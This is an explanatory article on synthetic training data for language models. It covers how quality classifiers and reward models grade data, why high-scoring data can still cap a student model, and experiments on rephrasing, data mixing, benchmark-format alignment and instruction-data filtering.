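# Synthetic training data that scores well but limits the model trained on it

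## What are quality scores, and what does it mean for data to cap a model?

Synthetic data is text, images or answers that one model, the generator, produces or rewrites and that developers use to train another model, the student. Developers use it because computing power grows considerably faster than the supply of web text (*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, 2026), while a generator can keep producing text for as long as someone pays to run it. Much of that text is wrong, repetitive or irrelevant, so a second program usually grades it before training starts. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, found that most methods sample a large pool of outputs and discard the ones that look poor.

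The grade is a quality score. For a dataset of a trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the scores may be most of what anyone knows about the data before paying for a training run. Yet a dataset can consist entirely of high-scoring examples and still impose a ceiling on the student, a level where performance stops improving even with more data of the same kind. The proxy gap is the difference between the performance the scores predict and the performance that training on the data produces.

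Training runs now use very large amounts of filtered and synthetic text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic web, code and science text for the Trinity models, the largest of which trained on 17 trillion tokens. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), web text selected by a filter or written by a model made up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of a 20-trillion-token run and about 38% in the second. Nobody can read this much text, so the grading is automatic too.

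### One pipeline from start to finish

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA made training text in Indian languages, many of which have little natural text online. For twelve of the languages, NVIDIA started with English documents of fewer than 4,096 tokens, mostly from a web collection called Nemotron-CC. An open model, Gemma-4-31B-it, translated each document in full, then compared the translation with its source and scored it from 0 to 100.

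The pipeline kept translations that scored 75 or more. It sent the rest back to the model for rewriting, with a list of the errors the model had found, and kept the rewrites only if they passed a second check. The model is acting as a verifier when it checks the translations. A verifier is any person, program or model that accepts or rejects individual examples. The cutoff sets the selection pressure, which is how strongly the pipeline favours high scores, so a cutoff of 95 would apply more pressure than one of 75. Another common selection method is best-of-n, where the generator writes n candidates for one prompt and the pipeline keeps the highest-scoring one.

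A different translation model handled ten more languages, which brought the corpus to about 2.83 trillion tokens. NVIDIA used only a small part of it. The training stage ran for 100 billion tokens, of which 10 billion were Indian-language text, both synthetic and natural. The other 90 billion continued the mixture from the previous stage. Afterwards, the model's scores on five Indian-language benchmarks were 5 to 10 percentage points higher.

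That is a good result, but it does not test the quality score. NVIDIA states that the comparison does not separate the synthetic text from the natural text. A before-and-after comparison of the whole stage also cannot show whether a cutoff of 75 chose better translations than a cutoff of 50, or no cutoff, would have. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model which judges its own translations may favour them. People reviewed samples to improve the prompts and checks, but did not review every document.

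Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, applied the score earlier, to the source documents rather than the generator's output. By default, they started with web pages that a classifier had rated highly. They used a model of about one billion parameters to rephrase roughly 10.5 billion tokens of these pages, for example as tutorials or tables. They mixed the result in equal parts with original web text (the mix-in data), trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student from scratch on 21 billion tokens, and averaged its results over twelve benchmarks. They changed one part of this pipeline at a time, so their experiments can show what a given part contributes, unlike NVIDIA's single production run.

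Developers also reuse each other's scores. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) uses the quality tiers that come with the Nemotron-CC datasets, repeating the highest and the synthetic tiers several times and leaving out the large medium tier. Any error in the original grading would carry over into that model.

### How developers build the scorers

A quality classifier is a small model that takes in a document and outputs a number. One way to build it needs two piles of text: a reference pile that the developer trusts, and a pile of unfiltered web pages. Havrilla and colleagues list several projects that worked this way. The classifier converts each document into numerical features, such as which words and short phrases occur in it, and combines them into an output between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights on those features until reference documents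 get outputs near 1 and web pages get outputs near 0. If the piles were of equal size and training worked perfectly, the score of a document x would be

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding x among the reference texts and p_web(x) the probability of finding it on the unfiltered web. The score therefore measures likeness to the reference pile. If that pile consists of encyclopedia articles, a dull article may well outrank a correct and useful forum answer.

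The alternative is to start from ratings. For the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which Niklaus and colleagues used, the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated the educational quality of web pages from 0 to 5. A small classifier learns to predict such ratings and then scores the rest of the web, because running the large model over every page would cost too much. Niklaus and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as high quality and 0 or 1 as low. The ratings do capture something that matters for training, since a student trained only on the high-rated pages averaged 11.82 on their benchmarks, against 8.83 for one trained only on the low-rated pages. But the ratings reflect how educational a page appears to a language model, and they weren't based on any student's results.

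Reward models serve mainly for answers to prompts. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the standard construction. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or a judging model preferred. The developer takes a language model and adds a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, converts two such numbers into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

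P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one, so the loss grows as the rejected answer's score approaches or exceeds the chosen answer's.

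Only the difference between two scores matters in this formula. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. Each training pair shares a prompt, so the model would fit its training data equally well if a different constant were added to the scores for each prompt. Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, which is the kind of comparison the reward model was trained on. A filtering pipeline that pools answers to a million prompts and keeps the top tenth also relies on comparisons across prompts, which the training did not determine.

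A high reward also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, because judges can prefer a fluent wrong answer. Developers who want correctness can train what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, which learns from answers labelled right or wrong and estimates the probability that an answer is right. In both cases, the judges assessed the answers as readers, and nobody asked them which answer would teach a student more.

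### Scores belong to examples, value to datasets

Both kinds of scorer grade one example at a time. Developers commonly grade a dataset by averaging its examples' scores, which Havrilla and colleagues write as Q(𝒟) = (1/n) Σ Q(ω), where the sum is over the n examples ω in the dataset 𝒟. In *What is data quality?*, Xie gives an extreme case in which this fails. Suppose the highest-scoring document on the web exists in a million copies. A developer who selects the million highest-scoring documents gets only copies of it, so the dataset has the highest possible average score but gives a model almost nothing to learn from. Removing duplicates would solve this case, as Xie says, but a score based on one document alone still doesn't reflect what else is in the dataset.

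Xie proposes treating quality as a property of the process that generates the data. Under this definition, data is good to the extent that a model trained on it does well on the tasks that matter, for a fixed student model, training procedure and compute budget. The definition includes the budget partly because developers adjust their filters to it. A developer whose budget covers fewer tokens will set a stricter threshold, and so will train on a different distribution of text.

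Experiments by Niklaus and colleagues show how much the value of a data mixture can differ from the average of its parts. Their student model averaged 11.82 after training on highly rated web pages alone, 12.32 on synthetic tutorials alone, and 14.30 on half of each. Averaging example scores would always place the mixture somewhere between its ingredients. Much of the gain from mixing came on tests of everyday language understanding, where training on synthetic text alone gave poor results. A tutorial's value to the student therefore depended on the rest of the training data.

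The best generator size may also depend on the size of the student. The same researchers varied both together. Data from a 1-billion-parameter generator gave the best results for the two smaller students, which had 500 million and 1.2 billion parameters. For students with 2.9 and 6.2 billion parameters, data from a 12-billion-parameter generator was best. Its leads for those two students, 0.43 and 0.21 points, are about as large as the variation measured between repeated runs, so this is only a hint.

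A student model can even do worse when trained on better-formed examples. Niklaus and colleagues inspected 1,000 synthetic mathematics problems from each of two generators of equal size. Every Qwen 3 output had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2 outputs contained a complete solution. A verifier that checked for completeness would have favoured Qwen 3. But across four text formats, students trained on SmolLM2's data averaged 16.55, while those trained on Qwen 3's data averaged 14.49. The researchers attribute the gap to variety, since 115 of the Qwen 3 outputs opened with identical words, while no opening in the SmolLM2 sample occurred more than three times. They also note that SmolLM2 had practised rewriting tasks during its own training, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gap is due to variety.

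### What a ceiling is

A disappointing result from one training run does not establish a ceiling. The definition concerns what happens as the amount of data grows, and researchers often describe that growth with a simple curve:

L(D) = E + A·D^(−α)

L(D) is the student's loss after training on D tokens, which measures how badly the student predicts held-out text. E is the loss that remains however large D becomes. The other term is the part of the loss that more data can remove. A sets its size at the start, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks. Ten times the data cuts the removable part in half if α = 0.3, but by only 37% if α = 0.2.

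A dataset can be worse than an alternative in any of these constants, and the consequences depend heavily on which one. The losses below come from the formula, with invented constants and D in billions of tokens.

| Dataset | E | A | α | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| Worse start (larger A) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 2.38 | 2.19 |
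| Slower learning (smaller α) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.26 | 2.80 | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| Ceiling (higher E), good start | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.90 | 2.60 | 2.45 | 2.38 |

A larger A multiplies the number of tokens needed by a constant factor. In this example the developer needs just under four times as many tokens as with the reference data to reach any given loss. With a smaller α, the factor grows as the target loss falls. Matching what the reference data achieves with 100 billion tokens takes ten times as many, and matching its result at 1 trillion takes about 32 times as many. For a developer with a finite budget, that can be as bad as a ceiling, though in principle more data still helps. With a higher E, no amount of data lets the developer catch up. The last dataset can never take the student below a loss of 2.3, while the reference data does so with less than a trillion tokens.

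The capped dataset, in the last row, is the best of the four at 10 billion tokens and the worst at 10 trillion. It falls behind the reference at around 26 billion tokens, so a developer who tested only below that point would choose it.

Some of E would remain with any dataset, because text is never fully predictable and a small student has limits of its own. The ceiling attributable to a dataset is therefore the amount by which its E exceeds the E of the best available alternative for the same student. Developers need a series of training runs of different sizes to estimate the constants for synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026), which introduces a fully synthetic training corpus, observes that the widely used "Chinchilla" coefficients came from web text, and there is no reason to expect synthetic text to share them.

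Loss also depends on which text it is measured on. A student trained on formulaic synthetic text will predict similar text very well, but that low loss is weak evidence of how useful the student will be elsewhere. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* avoids this problem by measuring loss on held-out web text. In experiments that started from only 200 million tokens of real text, adding rephrased versions lowered this loss, and the paper's methods kept lowering it as the amount of synthetic data grew. So synthetic data does not always cap a model within the range tested. When it does, a single round of training is enough to produce the cap, whereas model collapse is the degradation seen when models are trained repeatedly on model output without enough new information.

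Even a real plateau can be hard to interpret. NVIDIA trained one model on reasoning answers that came mainly from DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it largely stopped improving after one pass through them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that a later model, trained mainly on answers from Kimi K3, kept improving over several passes. NVIDIA guesses that Kimi K3 writes more concise and denser reasoning, which a smaller student needs to see more than once. But the student and the generator both changed, and repeated passes add no new answers. To find out whether the first dataset had the higher floor, NVIDIA would have to train the same student on growing amounts of fresh data from each generator.

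## How well do quality scores predict the value of pretraining data?

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Quality classifiers proved useful at this stage in 2024, when two projects filtered web text written by people. FineWeb-Edu kept the pages that its classifier rated most educational. DataComp-LM (DCLM) gave researchers a pool of 240 trillion tokens from the web and a common way to compare filters. It filtered its own dataset with a classifier that gives high scores to text resembling instructions and answers.

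Both filters saved a great deal of training. According to *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025), a model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu did about as well as one trained on 350 billion unfiltered tokens. DCLM's filtering produced a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, after 2.6 trillion tokens. *Language Models Improve When* (2025) compares ways of selecting web text across more than 500 trained models. Matching the performance of BETR, the paper's own selection method, took 4.7 times as much computing power with unfiltered data and 2.1 times as much with DCLM's dataset. Dividing the two figures suggests that DCLM's filter reduced the computing power needed to reach a given performance by a factor of roughly 2.2.

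Both filters achieved this by removing 90% of the data, which makes the result less suitable for long training runs such as Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025, *Nemotron-CC*). *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* studied classifiers that learn to recognise a small trusted dataset. Filtering with them improved the student on some tasks but did not consistently improve its ability to predict text from the trusted dataset itself. So a filter can help even when its score doesn't measure what its designers intended.

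All of these gains came from choosing among human-written pages, and the web contains a lot of spam and broken text for a classifier to remove. A language model that rewrites web pages produces little spam or broken text, so we need separate evidence on whether the same scores can distinguish good synthetic text from bad.

### Grading rephrased text

Niklaus and most of his co-authors work at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. The company's longer write-up of their rephrasing project covers 90 experiments and contains the most direct test of the scores. The researchers varied the prompt, the generator, the source text and the mix-in data, while keeping the 1.2-billion-parameter student and the twelve benchmarks described earlier.

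Each of these experiments took between 8 days and more than 15 months of GPU time. If a classifier could rank the rephrased text, developers could discard most candidates without training a model on them. Hugging Face therefore scored the text before and after rephrasing with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and compared the scores with the student models' results.

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. It orders the experiments once by score and once by student performance, and measures how closely the two orders agree:

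ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of experiments and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of experiment i. This form assumes no ties. A ρ of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen datasets also trains the better student. The conversion is approximate because it assumes that scores and results follow a joint normal distribution.

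| Score | ρ with average benchmark result | Chance of picking the better dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Change in DCLM score through rephrasing | 0.61 | 72% |
| DCLM score of the rephrased text | 0.56 | 70% |
| Educational score of the source text | 0.27 | 59% |
| Educational score of the rephrased text | −0.08 | 47% |

A random choice would be right 50% of the time, so the educational score of the synthetic text was no use for choosing between datasets. The same score was a little more informative when applied to the source pages. The DCLM score did noticeably better. It could help a developer decide which candidates to try first, but a developer who relied on it would still pick the worse of two datasets more than a quarter of the time.

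Hugging Face excluded seven early runs from this analysis because a bug had corrupted their input scores, which leaves 83. If these runs were independent, a measured correlation of 0.61 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.73, so the gap between 0.61 and 0.56 means little. The uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the runs share a generator or a source dataset. Each configuration also had only one training run, but that matters less here because repeated runs differ by a few tenths of a point, while the configurations differ by several points.

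The result reflects more than the quality of the classifiers, for two reasons. First, usually half of a student's training data was original web text, and the choice of that text could change the student's score by more than three points. Even a perfectly accurate quality score for the synthetic half would have missed this. Second, the experiments compared whole datasets, whereas FineWeb-Edu and DCLM had succeeded at choosing documents within one collection. These correlations therefore can't rule out that a developer might gain by dropping the lowest-scoring tenth of a synthetic dataset.

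These results are evidence against using an average quality score to choose a prompt or a generator. Hugging Face concludes that there is no substitute for training models on synthetic data and evaluating them. Every student model also trained on the same amount of data, so the experiments measure the gap between quality scores and training value only at that amount. They can't show whether any of the datasets limits how far a model can improve with more data.

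### Why tables lose points and train better students

Rephrasing raised the DCLM score in nearly every experiment, whatever the prompt or generator, so a rise alone is weak evidence of which dataset is better. Rephrasing usually lowered the educational score. Hugging Face found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier gives lower scores to tables, lists of questions and answers, and mathematical notation. Some of the best models were trained on data in these formats.

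The next table shows Niklaus and colleagues' results with one generator, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which rewrote highly rated web pages for the usual half-and-half mixture. The baseline is DCLM's filtered web text with no synthetic data added.

| Training data | Average result |
|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
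| FAQs | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM web text alone | 13.77 |
| Continuations of the page | 13.73 |
| Guided rewrites | 13.72 |
| Condensed paraphrases | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Lists of facts | 13.11 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
| Textbook-style passages | 11.81 |

The prompt in the last row asked for clear, high-quality English "like sentences in textbooks and Wikipedia", which is close to what a person would expect an educational classifier to rate highly. The student trained with its output did worst in the table, level with one trained only on the original highly rated pages (11.82).

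A falling educational score partly reflects the change of format and partly the way the source pages were selected. The classifier learned from ratings of ordinary web pages, and a grid of numbers or a string of equations probably looks unlike the pages that were rated highly, even when it contains the same facts. The source pages were chosen because they had scored 4 or 5 out of 5, so they had little room to improve. Some of those scores will also have been too high by chance, so almost any rewriting would tend to lower the average.

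The rewriting added things that a score for prose style may not measure. The table prompt had the generator pull out the main data points, arrange them under headings, and write a question that the table could answer. The maths prompt required a multi-step problem with every calculation shown. These prompts change what the student has to predict as well as how the page looks.

Scores had the same limitation when Niklaus and colleagues used them to choose source pages. They rewrote pages rated 0 or 1 as FAQs and mixed the result with highly rated web text. A model trained on this mix averaged 14.39, almost the same as the 14.45 it averaged when the source pages were rated 4 or 5. The source rating mattered more for tutorials (12.99 against 14.30), but tutorials based on the lowest-rated pages still gave a better result than the highest-rated pages unmodified. *Rephrasing natural text data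 with different languages and quality levels*, an earlier study, also found that rephrasing helped less as the quality of the source text rose. Discarding low-rated pages before rephrasing may therefore waste usable material.

Images provide another example. Developers often grade synthetic images with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches its caption. In 2024, researchers reported that synthetic images had CLIP scores at least as high as those of real images but trained worse models. Because CLIP scores each image against its own caption, a thousand nearly identical pictures of a dog would all score well, and a picture of an aircraft with the wrong number of windows might too.

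### The messy generator with the better students

SmolLM2's data trained better student models than Qwen 3's, even though Qwen 3's maths outputs were all well formed and many of SmolLM2's were incomplete. This is the clearest case in which a sensible inspection of the outputs would have led to the wrong choice.

Hugging Face reports that 99% of the Qwen 3 outputs showed their working step by step and 60% used formal mathematical notation. One is a problem about how many revolutions a disc makes in five minutes at 120 revolutions per minute, solved correctly by multiplying to get 600. SmolLM2's outputs ranged from 4 to 4,000 tokens, and one was only the phrase "Areas Where We Service". A simple rubric based on length and structure placed 45% of SmolLM2's outputs in the top class and 22% in the next. Another 25% lacked the expected structure, and 8% had fewer than 30 tokens.

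SmolLM2 beat the other generators as well as Qwen 3. It averaged 16.55 across four formats, compared with 15.54 for Falcon 3 and between 14.72 and 14.87 for the remaining three. The researchers think Qwen 3's outputs were so uniform that the student soon had little left to learn from them, which they call template collapse. Several of their other results make this explanation less certain.

The sample of 1,000 outputs per generator covered only the maths prompt, whereas SmolLM2 led on all eight prompts that Hugging Face tried. Repeated openings in maths problems can't explain a lead on tutorials unless Qwen 3's tutorials were repetitive too. Gemma 3's outputs also had varied openings, according to Niklaus and colleagues, but models trained on them did worse than those trained on SmolLM2's. When the researchers tried to increase variety by combining prompts, generators or both, no combination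 clearly beat the best single configuration, and results tended towards the average of the combined parts. Hugging Face suggests that variety may help only in longer runs, which is possible but untested here.

SmolLM2's earlier training on rewriting may explain the result instead, and Niklaus and colleagues name it as the likely source of the lead. About half of the lead in overall average also came from one test, SQuAD, in which the model answers questions about a short passage. Models trained on SmolLM2's text scored 59.67 on it, while those trained on Qwen 3's text scored 46.24. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores were almost level at 11.71 and 11.47.

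The published samples suggest how this could happen. Given an article about the architect Paul Revere Williams and told to write a maths problem, SmolLM2 produced a question about who he was, followed by a "solution" summarising his career. This fails as a maths problem but is a good reading-comprehension exercise. If many of SmolLM2's failures look like this, models trained on its output would have had extra training in the skill that SQuAD tests.

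The experiment shows that ranking the two generators by their share of well-formed answers put them in the wrong order. It doesn't show that the fragments helped, because no one removed the weakest third of SmolLM2's output and trained a student on the rest. The fragments may have done some harm that the better outputs outweighed.

The generator's size was also a poor guide to the value of its data. With the maths prompt, the student trained on data from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 15.31, while the one trained on data from the 27-billion-parameter version scored 14.76. Choosing the larger generator would have cost many times more and produced a slightly worse student. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* had already reported larger differences between model families than between model sizes.

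### What original text adds

Niklaus and colleagues tested four formats both alone and in a mixture. One was the tutorials described earlier, which produced a better student in a mixture than alone.

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half original web text | Gain from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 | 0.11 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 | 1.09 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 | 1.33 |
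| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 | 1.98 |

Mixing in original text helped every format, though by very different amounts. The maths problems benefited little, and a student trained on them alone still beat the DCLM baseline of 13.77. This weakens the general advice to always add original text, at least for a run of this length. The lack of variety could start to hurt a student only after far more tokens.

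Reading comprehension contributed more points to the largest gains, although the researchers attribute the gain mainly to everyday language understanding. Scores rose for all four formats on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likely continuation of a scene, and on PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge. For tutorials, however, mixing raised HellaSwag only from 6.39 to 7.71, while it raised SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, from 33.88 to 45.49. The SQuAD increase makes up about half of the improvement in the average.

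The choice of original text mattered too. The same highly rated tutorials gave an average of 14.30 when mixed with highly rated web text, and 13.61 when mixed with pages rated 0 or 1. Even the second mixture beat a dataset made up entirely of highly rated web pages by 1.79 points, although a pipeline that ranked documents by educational score would have rejected half of that mixture.

Good mix-in data could make up for much of the loss from poor source pages. Training on tutorials based on low-rated pages gave a result of 9.63 when they were mixed with more low-rated pages, 12.62 with DCLM text, and 12.99 with highly rated FineWeb pages. The tutorials came from the same source pages and prompt each time, so any quality score for them would have been the same in all three mixes, even though the results differed by up to 3.36 points.

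Hugging Face used these experiments, rather than the quality scores, to design a dataset called FinePhrase. SmolLM2 rewrote FineWeb documents as tables, tutorials, FAQs and maths problems, producing 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. The table version did best, reaching 17.18 when mixed with highly rated web text. Niklaus and colleagues report that this is 3.41 points above the DCLM baseline and 3.63 points above the high-quality synthetic part of Nemotron-CC.

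### Benchmarks are proxies too

These comparisons all treat the average benchmark result as the true value of a dataset. But a benchmark is a sample of tasks in a particular format, and synthetic text can resemble that format, which is known as benchmark-format alignment. A model trained on millions of short questions with answers may do better on a test in the same format, whether or not it has learned more about the world.

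SQuAD has a large influence on the rankings. Training on maths problems written by Gemma 3 raised the student's SQuAD score by 11.25 points over the DCLM baseline. Because SQuAD is one of twelve benchmarks, that gain adds a little over 0.9 points to the average, out of a total lead of 1.54. The student gained only 1.5 points on GSM8K, even though its synthetic data was supposed to be maths problems, and its scores on HellaSwag and PIQA fell. Hugging Face found the same pattern with all its new prompts, and describes rephrasing as trading common sense for factual recall.

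Selecting ordinary web text by its educational score involves a similar tradeoff. The student trained on pages rated 4 or 5 scored 17.31 on ARC, a set of school science questions, against 3.87 for the student trained on pages rated 0 or 1. On HellaSwag, the student trained on the low-rated pages did better, scoring 8.95 against 7.51. A different selection of benchmarks could have made the classifier look much worse or rephrasing look much less attractive.

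The correlations from the 90 experiments are subject to the same uncertainty. The DCLM score correlated best with table questions (0.47 to 0.54) and reading comprehension (0.49 to 0.52). It had almost no correlation with WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. DCLM's classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles instructions and answers, so it may predict results partly because that text shares a format with the tests. The educational score could likewise be a better predictor of other measures than its correlation of −0.08 suggests, because that correlation is with this particular average.

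Other researchers have said openly that resemblance to tests helps. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), an early study of rewriting web pages for pretraining, attributes its gains partly to a range of styles that closely reflects that of the evaluations. BETR goes further and selects documents by their resemblance to tests. It scores a sample of web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a small classifier to predict those scores, and applies the classifier to the whole collection. This method produced the saving over DCLM described above and improved results on nine of ten tasks.

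Some of BETR's gains seem to be real. *Language Models Improve When* reports that models trained on text selected for its similarity to a varied set of benchmarks, excluding those used for evaluation, still did at least as well as models trained on the comparison data. Selecting documents that resemble test material can therefore find text that is useful more widely. However, the experiment used human-written pages, whose format can't be changed to suit the test, whereas a generator can turn almost any page into a question and an answer.

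Format alignment also differs from contamination, in which test questions appear in the training data. Niklaus and colleagues checked for contamination and found 728 to 744 affected documents per billion tokens in each of their four formats. SmolLM2's data had 651 and Qwen 3's had 746, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain SmolLM2's advantage. The check can't detect format alignment in a student model trained on ten billion tokens that share the test questions' format but include none of the questions.

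## Do instruction data with high preference scores make better fine-tuned models?

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on instruction data, which pairs prompts with the answers the model should learn to give. These datasets contain thousands or millions of pairs rather than trillions of tokens, so it is practical to have a reward model or a large language model grade every answer. The grade estimates how much a reader would like the answer. The usual test of the fine-tuned model also relies on preference, with a judge choosing between answers. Because preference scores are used to grade both the training data and the resulting model, it is hard to tell whether the model has become more capable or has learned to produce answers that the judge scores highly.

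### Keeping the best-rated 18% of Alpaca

Alpaca is a set of 52,002 instruction examples from 2023, with answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this subset, on the full dataset, and on a random subset of the same size.

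GPT-4 then compared the students' answers to 730 test prompts and clearly preferred the students trained on the filtered subset to both of the others. Three people also compared the larger filtered student with the larger full-data student on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the filtered student won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times, so the preference wasn't unique to GPT-4.

The students also took four standard benchmarks. The last row averages the four.

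| Benchmark | 7B, random 9k | 7B, filtered 9k | 7B, all 52k | 13B, random 9k | 13B, filtered 9k | 13B, all 52k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 | 38.60 | 38.92 | 38.67 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 | 33.40 | 34.40 | 33.84 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 | 15.24 | 15.86 | 15.74 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 | 44.98 | 46.12 | 47.89 |
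| Average | 26.57 | 27.69 | 27.86 | 33.06 | 33.83 | 34.04 |

The filtered subset beat the random one in all eight comparisons, which is good evidence that filtering by ChatGPT's ratings selected more useful examples. Some of the margins are tiny, though. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the students trained on the filtered subset solved only one more problem.

The filtered students compare less favourably with students trained on the full dataset. They were slightly ahead on three benchmarks but about two points behind on MMLU, so their average was slightly lower at both sizes. GPT-4's strong preference for them therefore didn't reflect a broad gain in ability. Filtering did give almost the same benchmark performance with less than a fifth of the data, which cut the smaller model's training time from 80 minutes to 14.

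Chen and colleagues also trained students on 3,000 and 6,000 examples drawn at random from the filtered set. GPT-4's ratings of the students rose with each increase in data, up to the full 9,229 examples. By those ratings, about 6,000 filtered examples were enough to match the student trained on all of Alpaca.

### Copying the style without the knowledge

For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. They used up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers from three public sources, including conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

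Results differed on tests of specific abilities. Natural Questions tests knowledge of short facts, such as the year a team last won a title, and ChatGPT scored 31 on it. The table gives the scores of two LLaMA models before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers on all kinds of topics | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

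With more of the broad data, human ratings soon levelled off, and scores on tests of knowledge and programming stayed flat or fell. A larger base model raised both the ratings and the scores. The training answers came from a model that people liked, and people liked the students' answers too, but the students reached a ceiling where more data of the same kind added almost no ability.

Style, by contrast, transferred quickly. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, the imitator gave one 81% of the time, close to the 83% for ChatGPT when it answered the same prompts again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% after only 20 million tokens. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, one imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT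 had, but its explanation was wrong throughout.

The training objective helps to explain why this happens. Fine-tuning minimises

L(θ) = −(1/|𝒟|) Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where the sum runs over the prompts x and answers y in the dataset 𝒟, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student with parameters θ gives to the answer. An opening summary, a numbered list and a confident tone recur in thousands of answers, so almost every example teaches them. A particular date may occur only once. If the student doesn't already know the date, it can still lower its loss by learning that a confident date belongs at that point in the answer.

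Gudibande and colleagues describe fine-tuning as teaching a model to draw on knowledge it gained in pretraining. They warn that training a model on facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. A rater without specialist knowledge can see an answer's list format and tone but may miss a wrong date.

The fall from 17 to 10 probably overstates the loss of knowledge. Scoring on Natural Questions requires an exact match with the expected answer, so a chatty reply that contains the right name can count as wrong. The scoring may also have inflated the gains of the students trained on questions like those in the test. They saw only about 6,000 examples, which can't contain many of the facts tested, so much of their gain probably came from learning to answer briefly. The results are stronger evidence that the imitators gained little knowledge than that they lost any.

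### Matching the teacher to the student

The most capable model may not be the best generator if the student can't absorb everything in its answers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* with 20 generators and five students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The generators answered the same 100,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of each student on each set of answers. They evaluated the students on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a GPT model compares a student's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

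They repeated part of the experiment with a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives its average win rate on the two tests, in percent.

| Family of the generator | Size of the generator and result of the student |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 13.74; 7B: 21.61; 14B: 21.10; 32B: 20.14; 72B: 30.99 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 14.25; 70B: 17.91; 405B: 16.30 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 17.45; 9B: 24.00; 27B: 25.00 |

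Larger models did not reliably generate better training data. A student fine-tuned on data from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma did much better than one fine-tuned on data from a Llama 45 times as large, although the best student was fine-tuned on data from the largest Qwen. Xu and colleagues use the term "Larger Models' Paradox" for the failure of larger models to produce better training data than smaller ones in the same family.

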